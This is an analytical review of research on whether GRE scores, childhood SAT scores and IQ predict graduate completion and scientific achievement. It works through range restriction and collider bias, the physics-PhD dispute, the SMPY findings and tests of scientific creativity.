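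Their stronger objection is that the programme had admitted few people with low scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. The same objection applies to *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017), which found no correlation between quantitative scores and first-author papers at the University of North Carolina. It applies less to *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019), but that study had only 32 students.

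### Who finishes the degree

Petersen, Erenrich and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion*, studied doctoral students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at four state universities. According to *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences*, the GRE scores of these 1,805 students predicted neither how long they took to finish nor who left in the first year. Men who left without the degree had higher quantitative scores than men who finished. Bridgeman and Cline report averages of 742 and 723 on the old scale of 200 to 800. Perhaps men with strong quantitative skills had better offers outside the university, but the scores alone can't show that.

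Bridgeman and Cline found the opposite pattern among 315 chemistry students at two selective universities. Thirty percent of students in the bottom quarter for quantitative scores dropped out, compared with 14% in the top quarter. This difference is large in practice, although the correlation between scores and dropping out was only −0.18. In electrical and computer engineering, the figures were 37% and 24%, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Verbal and writing scores did not predict dropping out in either field.

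Even a very good test of reasoning would probably be a poor predictor of who completes a doctorate. In a national survey that Bridgeman and Cline cite, the eight most common reasons for leaving graduate school included family changes, conflicts with a job, money and dissatisfaction with the programme. Lack of ability was not among the eight, although people may be reluctant to give it as a reason.

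### Research master's students in the Netherlands

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Europe, where few science programmes use the GRE. Kurysheva and colleagues gave the GRE General Test to 167 students starting research master's degrees in STEM fields at a Dutch university. The university hadn't used GRE scores to admit them, and their scores covered almost the whole scale. The students had prepared for a median of 20 minutes.

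For 84 life science students, Kurysheva and colleagues also compared the scores with performance in a nine-month research internship. Supervisors gave each student an overall grade and rated specific skills on a three-level scale. The category "performing research", for example, covered designing a research plan, analysing data and discussing the results. The table shows how much variance the three GRE scores explained beyond what undergraduate grades explained.

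| Outcome | Students | Extra variance explained by the GRE |
|---|---|---|
| Master's grades | 161 | 16% |
| Internship grade | 84 | 20% |
| Performing research | 84 | 22% |
| Practical skills | 84 | 12% |
| Content of the research report | 84 | 9% |
| Structure and style of the report | 84 | 6% |

The verbal score did most of the work for the research ratings. Taking parents' education into account barely changed the results.

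These figures are far higher than those from Vanderbilt, plausibly because the scores were more widely spread. But the sample was only 84 students, all volunteers. An extra 22% of variance is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.47, and with so few students the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.6. Because the sample was small, the researchers accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. ETS supplied the test papers, and one author worked there at the time.

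Language may also have played a part. The programmes were taught in English, probably a second language for most of the students, and supervisors may have given better ratings to those who could explain their work fluently. In the 2001 meta-analysis, verbal scores had an uncorrected correlation of 0.40 with faculty ratings among non-native speakers, compared with 0.23 in the main analysis. But quantitative scores correlated just as strongly among non-native speakers, at 0.41, so fluency can't be the whole explanation.

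The Dutch study measured supervisors' opinions of a supervised project, not papers or discoveries, so it fits the older American finding that the GRE predicts ratings of students better than it predicts their output. Kurysheva and colleagues also cite a Swiss study by Zimmermann and colleagues in which GRE scores predicted master's grades but not thesis grades. The supervisors may have marked theses by different standards, which would weaken any correlation.

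### The gap between coursework and research

ETS claims only that the GRE predicts first-year grades, as Feldon and colleagues note. Like the GRE, course exams consist of problems with known answers, to be solved in a fixed time. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues suggest that both reward attention, time management and checking one's work. A doctoral student, by contrast, has to find a problem worth solving and may then spend months on experiments that fail. Kuncel and colleagues expected GRE scores to correlate only weakly with publication, because the GRE measures what people can do when they try hard for a few hours, while publishing also depends on interest in research and on persistence with journals and reviewers.

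Admissions test scores correlate more strongly with first-year grades than with research output, and noise in the measures of research output is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For the quantitative section, the corrected correlation is 0.38 with first-year grades and 0.11 with research output. Random error in the output measures could account for that difference only if their reliability were about 0.08, which is implausibly low. For subject tests, the correlations are 0.45 and 0.21, and the reliability would have to be about 0.22. That is still low, but it is more plausible for students who have published only one or two papers.

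By Taylor and Russell's figures, a programme that took the top tenth of its applicants on the quantitative section would raise its share of above-average researchers from 50% to about 57%. Using a subject test instead would raise it to about 64%. Either test would raise the share of students with above-average first-year grades to more than 70%.

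## How selection hides or reverses correlations

Most studies of admissions tests have data only on admitted students, but a committee needs to know how well the test predicts performance among all applicants. The correlation between test scores and performance can differ greatly between these two groups, and some methods of selection reverse its sign.

### Range restriction

The simplest distortion is range restriction, the narrower spread of scores in a selected group. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) illustrates this with age and athletic performance. A study of only college-age students would probably find no effect of age, although toddlers and eighty-year-olds run more slowly than twenty-year-olds.

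When a programme selects on the test alone, the size of the distortion follows from a little algebra. Among applicants, with both measures in standard units, performance equals r times the test score plus an independent error with a variance of 1 − r². Selection shrinks the standard deviation of the test scores to a fraction, u, of its value among applicants. It doesn't change how much performance rises with each point on the test, and it leaves the errors as widely spread as before. Among the people admitted, the part of performance that goes with the test therefore has a standard deviation of ru, and performance as a whole has a variance of 1 − r² + r²u². The correlation is the first standard deviation divided by the second:

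restricted r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose a test correlates at 0.4 with performance among applicants, and selection halves the standard deviation of scores. The correlation among admitted students is then 0.2/√0.88, or about 0.21. The variance explained falls from 16% to less than 5%, although the test is just as good.

The table shows what happens when test scores follow a bell curve and a programme admits everyone above a cut-off.

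| Share admitted | Remaining spread (u) | r = 0.2 among applicants | r = 0.4 among applicants | r = 0.6 among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Top quarter | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Top hundredth | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Range restriction of this kind makes a correlation smaller but can't reverse it. It is also a poor explanation for why the GRE predicts coursework so much better than research. Programmes select students before either outcome, so the restriction lowers both correlations. Selection would have to cut the spread of GRE scores to about a fifth of its original size to reduce a correlation of 0.38, the corrected figure for first-year grades, to 0.08, the uncorrected figure for research output. In the studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled,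 about three-quarters of the spread remained.

### Compensatory selection

Committees rarely select on a test alone. An applicant with a low score gets in only if something else is strong, such as research experience, while an applicant with a high score can get in with a weaker record. Low scorers who are admitted therefore tend to have other strengths, so comparing them with high scorers also means comparing people with more research experience to people with less.

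This is an example of collider bias, a false or distorted correlation between two traits that arises when only people selected on both are studied. A collider is something that two other things both influence. Here it is admission, which both test scores and research experience influence. The same bias occurs in basketball, where height helps, but a short man has to be exceptionally skilled to reach the NBA, the top American professional league. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) remarks that short players seem to do pretty well there.

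Small simulated admissions for 100,000 students who had two unrelated traits, such as a GRE score and research experience. Each trait explained 25% of the variance in performance (a correlation of 0.5), and chance accounted for the other half. The simulated programmes admitted the top 23%. Among admitted students, the correlations between the traits and performance depended as much on the admissions rule as on the traits' real effects, and under some rules they were close to zero or negative.

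If we simplify this model so that performance rises linearly with each trait, we can work out the correlations by hand. When the committee adds the two traits with equal weight and admits the top 23%, the test's correlation with performance falls from 0.5 among applicants to 0.19 among those admitted. Test scores and research experience, which are unrelated before selection, correlate at −0.62 after it.

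The correlation turns negative when the committee relies too heavily on the test. Suppose it gives the test twice as much weight as experience, although the two matter equally for research. One student is three points above average on the test and average in experience, and another is two points above average on each. Both have an admissions total of 6, but the second student will usually do better research. Among all students with the same total, the test correlates with performance at −0.30, compared with +0.5 among applicants. A single department's students can have nearly the same total, because its strongest applicants go to more prestigious departments and it rejects the weakest.

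Successful people with low scores are weak evidence against a test. Small discusses a study by Levesque, Bezanson and Tremblay, who found that physics GRE scores varied widely among astronomers with competitive postdoctoral fellowships and saw no evidence that the test predicts success. The American Astronomical Society later called on programmes to drop the GRE or give it less weight. But if success depends on several traits, many fellows will have low scores even when the test is valid. Checking its validity would also require the scores of people who didn't get fellowships.

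### The dispute over physics doctorates

The best-known argument over selection and the GRE began with *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2019). The study covered about one in eight American physics doctoral students from 2000 to 2010, nearly 4,000 people in 27 programmes according to Equity in Graduate Education's *Virtual Journal Club*. It used undergraduate grades and GRE quantitative, verbal and physics scores to predict who completed the doctorate. Grades were statistically significant in all four models, the quantitative score in two, and the verbal and physics scores in none. Miller and colleagues concluded that these measures predict completion less well than admissions committees presume.

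Weissman (2020), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, objected to almost every step of the analysis. One of his main objections was that the models controlled for programme rank, which introduces a form of collider bias. Students who entered a top-ranked programme despite low scores probably had outstanding letters or research experience, and students with high scores at a low-ranked programme may have had a weakness that kept them out of better ones. Comparing students at programmes of similar rank can therefore hide a real advantage of high scores.

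In *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access"*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) defend including rank by pointing out that highly ranked programmes may fund and mentor students differently. If high scorers go to programmes that support their students better, a model without rank would credit the test with the effect of that support. Both sides have identified a real bias, and the two biases push the estimate in opposite directions. A letter in Physics Today's *The usefulness of GRE scores* observes that the original study gives readers no way to choose between explanations of why a programme's rank predicts completion.

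Miller and colleagues then fitted a model without rank and got almost the same result for the physics test, which they took as evidence that collider bias was minimal. But this model measured each student's score relative to the average of the student's own programme, so it still compared students admitted by the same programme. Compensatory selection biases those comparisons, and the new model therefore doesn't answer Weissman's objection.

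The result is also weaker evidence against the physics score than it sounds. The score's effect had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. For men, the fitted model implies a completion rate of about 76% for students 40 percentile points below their programme's average and 83% for those 40 points above it. The margin of error runs from almost no difference to a gap between about 71% and 86%. This range illustrates Weissman's criticism that the original paper blurred the difference between failing to detect an effect and showing that there is none.

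He also objected to testing the quantitative and physics scores separately for significance, because they correlated at 0.55 in the sample. When both are in a model, each coefficient measures only what that test adds to the other, so both can miss significance even if the tests are useful together. Miller and colleagues replied that the overlap was too small to cause trouble. They accepted that the original paper had calculated the margins of error in one figure as if the errors in the coefficients were unrelated, and that the correct margins were about a third as wide.

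Their reply also contains a better test of whether GRE scores improve the forecast of who will finish. They compared models using a version of the Akaike information criterion, which favours models that fit the data well but penalises each extra variable. They treated two models as equivalent if they were within two points of each other, and one as substantially better if it led by six or more. For all students, the model with grades and all three GRE scores was substantially better than the model with grades alone, leading by 7.6 points. For American men the two models were equivalent, and for American women, a much smaller group, grades alone did better by 4.5 points.

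Range restriction probably also hid some of the relationship. Miller and colleagues write that the middle half of their students spanned about two-thirds as wide a range of quantitative scores as the middle half of all physics test takers, but the ranges they print are 10 and 22 percentile points, a ratio of less than half. If the standard deviation shrank by the same proportion, a correlation of 0.10 in the sample would correspond to about 0.22 among all test takers. For the physics test, the ranges were 43 and 49 points, so restriction had little effect.

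Weissman's criticisms undermine the claim that the GRE fails to predict completion, but they don't show that it predicts completion strongly. Even at the end of the interval most favourable to the physics test, most low scorers finish their degrees. Completion is also only loosely related to research ability, so we can't learn much from either side's numbers about who becomes a good physicist.

### The Vanderbilt students admitted without regard to scores

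A programme can avoid much of this distortion by ignoring test scores when it selects students. From 2007 to 2011, a Vanderbilt University biomedical programme for students from underrepresented groups collected applicants' GRE scores but selected mainly on letters of recommendation, personal statements and interviews. Sealy and colleagues report that the programme admitted 32 students with scores from the 1st to the 91st percentile. Low scorers didn't need special strengths to make up for their scores, so compensatory selection should have been slight.

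The analysis covered 28 people with doctorates, because two students left with health problems and two finished with a master's degree. Sealy and colleagues found no significant link between scores and papers, fellowships or time to the degree. They acknowledge that the group was small but claim enough precision to "rule out even mild relationships".

Their own margins of error contradict this. They estimate that students with quantitative scores 20 percentile points higher published 15% more papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. But the lowest and highest quantitative scores in the group were roughly 80 points apart. Over that gap, the same estimate compounds to 75% more papers, with an interval from 18% fewer to 3.7 times as many. An effect near the top of that interval would make the test one of the best predictors of research output ever found.

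With 28 students, a correlation has a margin of error of nearly ±0.4, and a study this small would have only about a one in three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Supervisors' ratings covered only 22 students. Sealy and colleagues write that students with better ratings had significantly lower scores, but the intervals they report for the ratings include a difference of zero.

The study is more informative about the other methods of selection, letters and interviews. The 28 graduates published a median of 5.5 papers, and a median of two as first author. The 209 students whom Vanderbilt admitted in the usual way had much higher scores but similar medians, five and two. Letters and interviews can evidently help identify people with low scores who will do well. But the programme also chose mentors for their skill at mentoring, so good supervision may partly explain the graduates'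 results.

### Early stars and later stars

Selection is an even harder problem in studies of the very best, because they exclude nearly everyone from the start. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic athletes, chess players and composers, in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, published in *Science*. They claim that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are mostly different people (nearly 90%), and that among adults at the highest levels, those with the best peak performance had done worse than their peers when young.

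The 90% figure combines two proportions. In the sports data, 18% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors later did so as seniors, and 28% of senior internationals had also been junior internationals. If p is the first proportion and q the second, the review's formula for the share of "identical" people is

p / (1 + p(1 − q)/q)

This is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. Let I be the number in both. The early group then has I/p members and the later group has I/q, so the number in at least one group is I/p + I/q − I. Dividing I by that gives the formula. With 18% and 28%, the result is about 12%, close to the 13% that Güllich and colleagues report from unrounded figures.

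The formula is a standard measure of overlap, but it gives low values even when the groups share many members. Two groups of 100 people with 50 in common contain 150 people in total, so their overlap is 50 out of 150, or 33%. They therefore count as 67% different, even though half of each group is also in the other.

Groups of different sizes make the problem worse. Güllich and colleagues compare the top 1% in childhood cognitive ability, using data from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth among other sources, with the top 5% of earners in their thirties. They report that the two groups are 99% different. If childhood ability predicted earnings perfectly, everyone in the top 1% would be among the top 5% of earners but would fill only a fifth of the places, so the groups would still be 80% different. With no relationship, they would be 99.2% different. At a correlation of 0.3, a child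 in the top 1% has about a 19% chance of becoming a top earner, nearly four times the average, but the groups are still 97% different. The reported 99% does point to a weak link in these data, but it is far less dramatic than it sounds, and salary is a poor measure of exceptional achievement.

Another objection is that most top adults weren't young stars partly because there are so few young stars. Imagine 100,000 young athletes, of whom 1,000 compete internationally as juniors. If 180 of those juniors become senior internationals and make up 28% of all senior internationals, the other 463 come from the remaining 99,000 athletes. Most senior internationals are therefore not former junior stars, even though a junior star's chance of becoming one is 18%, compared with under 0.5% for anyone else.

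Güllich and colleagues accept this arithmetic, and estimate that the odds of reaching senior international level are about 49 times higher for junior internationals. They still conclude that early top performance is not a sensible criterion for selecting people with long-term potential. That doesn't follow if places are scarce. A programme that admitted only junior stars would miss most future champions, but it would admit far more of them per place than one that chose at random from everyone else.

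The claim that the best adults started more slowly is harder to explain by counting. For example, the review reports that Nobel laureates had lower early citation rankings than nominees who had not won. Chess players ranked in the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but their ratings at age 14 were 62 points lower. That comparison involves only 15 players against nine.

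In a critique quoted in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias*, Michel Nivard responded that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the negative relationship among elites is "the mechanical consequence of selection". He argues that entry to an elite sample depends on both early and adult performance, which makes elite status a collider. Someone who was unremarkable when young gets in only with an outstanding adult record, while an early star can get in with a more modest one.

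Whether this explains the result depends on how people were selected for each sample. Suppose early and adult performance correlate at 0.5 in the population. If researchers take the top 5% on the sum of the two, the correlation in their sample is −0.41. If they take the top 5% on adult performance alone, it is +0.21, because the ordinary range-restriction formula applies, and it shrinks the correlation without changing its sign. World chess rankings depend on adult results, so Nivard's argument fits them less well, although the chess comparison has only 24 players and its result could easily be due to chance. The argument fits the Nobel comparison better, because scientists whose later work fell short of the prize may have needed a strong early record to be nominated. Selection can also happen earlier, if young people with poor results keep training or keep their funding only when they are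 improving fast.

In their *Science* review, Güllich and colleagues argue that neither range restriction nor regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones) would produce a negative relationship. They are right, at least in a straight-line model, but their answer doesn't address collider bias, which can produce one. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, reports that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's correlation with performance among elites, both in simulations and in longitudinal data from chess and athletics. The size of the effect depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined elite performance.

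The review's advice that young people should practise several disciplines before specialising rests on the same kind of comparison, between the very best and the nearly best. It would be safer to follow a whole cohort of young people over time, including those who give up. Readers commenting on The Common Reader also suggest taking all adults above a fixed standard and looking back at their early records. This works only if the standard depends on adult performance alone.

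### When a correction is legitimate

If a programme selected students on the test, researchers can reverse the range-restriction formula to estimate the correlation among applicants:

applicant r = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

Here r is the correlation among admitted students. If the spread among them is half the original, the correction raises a correlation of 0.21 back to 0.4. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, part of a dispute over such corrections in hiring research, defends the principle of correcting because employers want to know how well a test works among applicants. It adds that the information needed to estimate the degree of restriction must be available.

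Correcting a correlation for range restriction requires the standard deviation of scores among applicants as well as among those admitted. The applicant group must consist of people the department could actually choose from. Miller and colleagues were right to compare their students with people who intended to study physics, because a physics department doesn't choose among everyone who takes the GRE. The correction also works only if the relationship between test scores and performance is a straight line and prediction errors are equally large at every score. Researchers can check both conditions among admitted students but have to assume them for people who weren't admitted.

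The right correction depends above all on how the committee chose. If it used several measures and recorded them all, a more general correction can take them into account. If it also relied on unrecorded impressions, the simple formula can fail badly. In the simplified version of Small's model with equal weights, the test's correlation among admitted students is 0.19, and its spread is 79% of the original. The formula raises the correlation to 0.24, less than half the true value of 0.5. Among students with the same total in a system that counts the test double, the formula changes the correlation from −0.30 to −0.58, even further from the true value.

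Correcting for selection also enlarges the margin of error. If selection halved the spread of scores, an observed correlation of 0.05 ± 0.12 becomes roughly 0.10 ± 0.24, so a small study remains just as inconclusive. Better evidence would come from programmes that recorded scores, hid them from their admissions committees and followed several hundred students. Miller and colleagues oppose a randomised trial of GRE-based admissions, partly because programmes would have to volunteer, which could introduce new collider effects. But volunteering would mainly limit which programmes the result applied to, because within each participating programme, low scorers would no longer need to be better at something else to get in.

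## Whether more ability still matters among the most able

Most applicants for science doctorates are well above average on tests of reasoning, so departments need to know whether differences among very able people still matter. According to the threshold hypothesis, above some level, people with more measured ability achieve no more in science, on average, than people with less. The threshold is usually set at an intelligence quotient (IQ) of 120, as Stewart-Williams notes in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*. IQ scales have an average of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in eleven scores above 120.

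If there is a threshold, average achievement is the same at every score above it. A weaker claim is that average achievement keeps rising but scores account for only a small part of the differences between people. With a threshold at an IQ of 120, a department gains nothing by choosing an applicant with an IQ of 145 over an otherwise equal one with 125. If only the weaker claim is true, the department gains a little each time, and the gains add up over many admissions. A threshold is also different from a floor, which is a score below which hardly anyone succeeds. Science could have a floor at 110 and no threshold.

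A weak correlation between ability and achievement among scientists can't show that more ability stops mattering above some threshold. Any group of able people spans a narrow range of ability, which weakens the correlation even if achievement rises steadily with ability. To test for a threshold, researchers have to compare people at several levels above it, using a test hard enough to tell them apart.

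### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

The psychologist Lewis Terman began following children from roughly the top 1% of ability around 1920. Few of them were far above that level (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001), and Terman did not study those few systematically. The main evidence against a threshold comes from the later Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), founded by Julian Stanley. Its researchers follow more than 5,000 people whom talent searches identified in adolescence between 1972 and 1997 (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006, *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*).

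The participants took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, by the age of 13, when their scores were still spread out. At 17 or 18, the usual age, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum, so the test could not have separated them. According to *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), a score of 500 on the mathematics section marked the top 1 in 200 of the age group, and 700 marked the top 1 in 10,000.

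Even this test was too easy for some participants. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) report in *Who Rises to the Top* that 21 participants who later took degrees in astronomy and physics had averaged 740 out of 800 before they were 13. A ceiling on scores hides differences among the most able, which makes it harder to detect any advantage some of them have over others.

Lubinski and Benbow divided over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. More than 25 years later, the top quarter was much more likely than the bottom quarter to have achieved rare outcomes, including doctorates, scientific publications and patents. If more ability stopped mattering above an IQ of 120, or above any other threshold below the top 1%, the quarters should have done equally well.

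Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) report this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, which followed 1,586 participants for more than 25 years. The pattern held whether the highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. This suggests that the advantage of high scorers is not explained entirely by their taking more degrees and so getting jobs in which people publish.

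Higher scorers did better than lower scorers with the same degree, and this comparison may understate the advantage of a high score. Someone who earned a doctorate despite a lower score probably had other strengths, such as unusual persistence, just as low scorers at selective programmes often do.

### Large ratios and small correlations

A large gap between the top and bottom quarters can occur with a very small correlation. Suppose 1,000 people are split into four equal groups by test score, and the shares holding a patent, from the lowest group to the highest, are 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. People in the highest group are four times as likely to hold a patent as those in the lowest. But the correlation between a person's group and holding a patent is only 0.10, so the group explains about 1% of the variance in patent holding. The correlation is small because 950 of the 1,000 people have no patent,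 including 230 of the 250 in the highest group.

Lubinski and Benbow compare the quarters by odds ratios, which can make the differences between them look even larger. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of one group and 50% of another earn doctorates, people in the second group are 2.5 times as likely to earn one, but the odds ratio is 4.

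The same kind of pattern would appear if achievement rose steadily with ability and there were no threshold. Suppose that ability and achievement follow bell curves and correlate at 0.4 in the whole population, and that the top 1% of achievers get patents. Among the most able 1%, about 7% of people in the bottom quarter would then get a patent, compared with about 12% in the top quarter. The correlation between ability and getting a patent within this group would be less than 0.1, and someone who saw only that correlation might easily infer a threshold.

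Lubinski and Benbow stress that over a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1%, but the range is that wide because of a few extreme scorers. On a bell curve, half of the top 1% are within about four IQ points of the cut-off, so most people in a sample of the top 1% differ little in ability.

Absolute rates of success in research are modest even among the extreme scorers. The table shows Lubinski and Benbow's figures for two groups who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning by age 13. The groups are 320 people from SMPY and 259 from a talent search at Duke University.

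| Accomplishment | US population | SMPY group | Duke group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | under 2% | 44% | 37% |
| At least one refereed publication | under 1% for STEM | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | no figure | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Grant from the National Science Foundation | no figure | 6% | 4% |

Kell and colleagues put the share of the whole top 1% with doctorates at about 23%, roughly half the SMPY group's rate. That suggests the advantage of greater ability continues well beyond the top 1%. But about three-quarters of the SMPY group had no refereed publication. The two groups' publication rates also differ by 15 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Both groups had passed the same cut-off, so something else must account for the gap, perhaps differences in how researchers searched for papers.

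### Tests of people who were already scientists

In the 1950s the psychologist Anne Roe did the reverse, testing scientists who were already successful. The blog post *Annals of psychometry* (2008) summarises her results. She chose 64 eminent scientists using membership lists and expert evaluators, and built tests of verbal, spatial and mathematical reasoning from difficult problems supplied by the Educational Testing Service. To convert the scores to an IQ scale, she gave the same tests to doctoral students at Columbia's Teachers College, who also took standard IQ tests.

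The scientists' median scores were 166 for verbal, 137 for spatial and 154 for mathematical reasoning. The lowest scores were 121, 123 and 128, respectively. The blogger argues that these high medians are evidence against a threshold above which more ability makes no difference. People with science doctorates average an IQ of about 130, and if the threshold were at that level, eminent scientists should score about the same as other scientists.

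That reasoning is sound, but the comparison is weak because Roe had no group of ordinary scientists who took the same tests, so her scores can only be compared with an average from other tests. Her conversion to IQ also gives scores far beyond what standard tests can measure. The highest mathematics score converts to 194, which fewer than one person in a billion would reach if IQ followed a bell curve. And because everyone in her sample was eminent, her data can't show how the chance of becoming eminent changes with the score.

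Roe's tests were much harder than ordinary IQ tests, but the physicists who tried her mathematics test solved nearly all of it, so she gave it only to the other groups. The low ceilings of ordinary tests may explain a popular counterexample. The physicist Richard Feynman reportedly scored 124 on a school IQ test, but he later got the top score in the United States in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The blogger suspects that the school test could not measure how good he was at mathematics.

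The fields also had different strengths. The experimental physicists had the lowest median verbal score of any group. The anthropologists solved a median of 9.2 out of 30 mathematics problems, compared with 16.8 for the biologists. Eminence evidently doesn't require an exceptional score on every kind of test.

Walberg, Rasher and Hase (1978), in *IQ Correlates with High Eminence*, compared 282 eminent people, including scientists, artists and statesmen. Measures of their eminence taken from encyclopedia articles correlated at 0.33 with IQs estimated from biographical sources. A correlation that high within such a select group would be strong evidence against a threshold above which more ability stops mattering, if the IQs had come from tests. But more famous people have fuller biographies, with more stories of early brilliance, so fame may have raised the IQ estimates.

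In a 1966 study, Alan Bayer and John Folger found almost no correlation between biochemists' intelligence test scores and their citations. This result is compatible with a threshold above which more ability stops mattering, but also with a weak relationship that continues among the most able. Citations are a more demanding criterion than a single patent or paper, because they distinguish between people who all publish. But range restriction could have hidden a modest correlation, since the biochemists all had doctorates, and so could noise in the citation counts. A standard intelligence test may also have given the ablest people similar scores near its maximum.

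### Opportunity and choice of career

Most high scorers publish little or nothing, so ability alone is not enough for a research career. This isn't evidence that ability stops mattering above some threshold, because A(x) can rise steadily even if most people at every score publish nothing. A more serious objection to the SMPY results is that high scorers may have had better opportunities.

A high score at 13 can itself create opportunities. Stanley wanted to nurture the children's talent as well as observe it, according to Nature (2016). Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues explain that talent searches invite high scorers to summer programmes where they typically complete a full high school course in three weeks. Invitations based on a fixed cutoff score can't explain a later gap between two groups who both qualify. But parents and schools may do more for a child who scores 750 than for one who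 scores 520, and some of the gap could come from that help.

Extra help seems to matter. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2012), in *When Less Is More*, matched 363 mathematically precocious students who had skipped a grade with 657 similar students who had not. The grade skippers were more likely to pursue advanced STEM degrees and to publish in STEM, but matching can't fully rule out that they were already keener on science.

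The clearest evidence on opportunity comes from comparing generations. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues collected doctorate rates from three studies of people in about the top 1% of ability. In Terman's study, 27% of men and 4% of women earned doctorates. In a study launched in 1960, the figures were 30% and 5%. In SMPY's cohorts from the 1970s, they were 28% and 24%. A change in women's ability could hardly explain why their rate rose about fivefold while men's barely changed. Opportunity can make a large difference between people of similar ability, but the change between generations doesn't explain why higher scorers did better within a single cohort.

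Career choice is harder to deal with, because only people who go into science or engineering are likely to publish or patent in those fields, and many very able people become lawyers, doctors or executives. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues found that 14.5% of participants in the top 1 in 10,000 held a patent by their mid-thirties, as did 19% of those who had qualified by their mathematics scores. The figure was 26.6% in a group recruited as graduate students in leading science and engineering programmes.

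The pattern of a person's abilities helps to predict which field they enter. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) looked separately at the sum of participants' mathematics and verbal scores and the difference between them. The difference at age 13 helped predict whether their later creative work was literary or scientific. Lubinski and Benbow describe a related analysis of 563 participants who also took spatial tests. By the age of 48, 160 of them had published a refereed paper or received a patent. Mathematics and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variance in which of four kinds of work these people had produced, and adding spatial scores raised this to 18%. These percentages don't measure how well the scores predict the quality of the work.

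The proportions with a patent or publication in the 2008 study therefore reflect both who went into science and who did well there. Sorting people by degree removes only part of the problem, because a doctorate can be in history as well as physics. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), who defend the SMPY findings in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, reject a threshold but argue that interests and lifestyle preferences also affect careers, even among the gifted. A committee choosing among applicants already set on chemistry knows their field, so it would gain less from the test than the SMPY comparisons suggest.

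### A floor, a threshold and a slope

The lowest scores in Roe's study suggest that few people become eminent scientists with only average reasoning ability. But universities select students partly by exams, so people with low scores may never get a chance to do research. The minimum score of around 120 among eminent scientists could reflect what it takes to get into a university, what it takes to do research, or both.

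There is good evidence that the chance of publishing or patenting in science keeps rising with ability past an IQ of 120, at least up to the top 1%. More ability could stop mattering at some level too high for the SAT at age 13 to measure, but that would affect very few applicants.

Among the most able, higher scores probably do go with more success in research, but the slope is too shallow to predict much about an individual. The slope may also flatten at higher scores without reaching zero, since the proportion of people with publications could keep rising even if each extra point added less than the one before. Measuring the slope among working scientists would require a hard test at the start of their training, a large group in a single field, and a measure of the quality of their findings.

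## Tests of scientific reasoning and creativity

Admissions tests and general ability tests leave most of the differences in research success unexplained. Some psychologists have therefore tried to measure research ability more directly by giving people small research tasks, such as explaining a puzzling result or finding the flaw in an experiment. Others have tested creativity with short puzzles that have no scientific content.

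### Frederiksen and Ward's tests

Cliff and Cliff (1963), in *Formulating Hypotheses*, found no relationship between mechanical engineering students' scores on a test of the same name and their grades in courses that stressed creative design. Evans, Frederiksen and Ward (1973), in *Development of Provisional Criteria for the Study of Scientific Creativity*, tested the ability of 400 college students to formulate hypotheses and reliably scored both the number and the quality of the students' hypotheses.

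The most thorough attempt, Frederiksen and Ward's *Measures for the Study of Creativity in Scientific Problem-Solving* (1978), followed soon after. It describes four tests for future psychologists, based partly on a 1949 study of what researchers in 20 laboratories did. In Formulating Hypotheses, candidates explain a research finding. In Evaluating Proposals, they criticise students' plans for studies. In Solving Methodological Problems, they suggest ways around a difficulty in planning a study. In Measuring Constructs, they suggest ways to observe a trait such as bigotry without relying on ratings or self-reports.

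One Formulating Hypotheses item shows the IQs of 822 children at ages 8 and 10. The children who had weighed least at birth averaged about 85, and those who had weighed most averaged about 96. The candidate writes hypotheses that might explain the difference and marks the best one. A reasonable answer would be that poverty lowers both birth weight and IQ.

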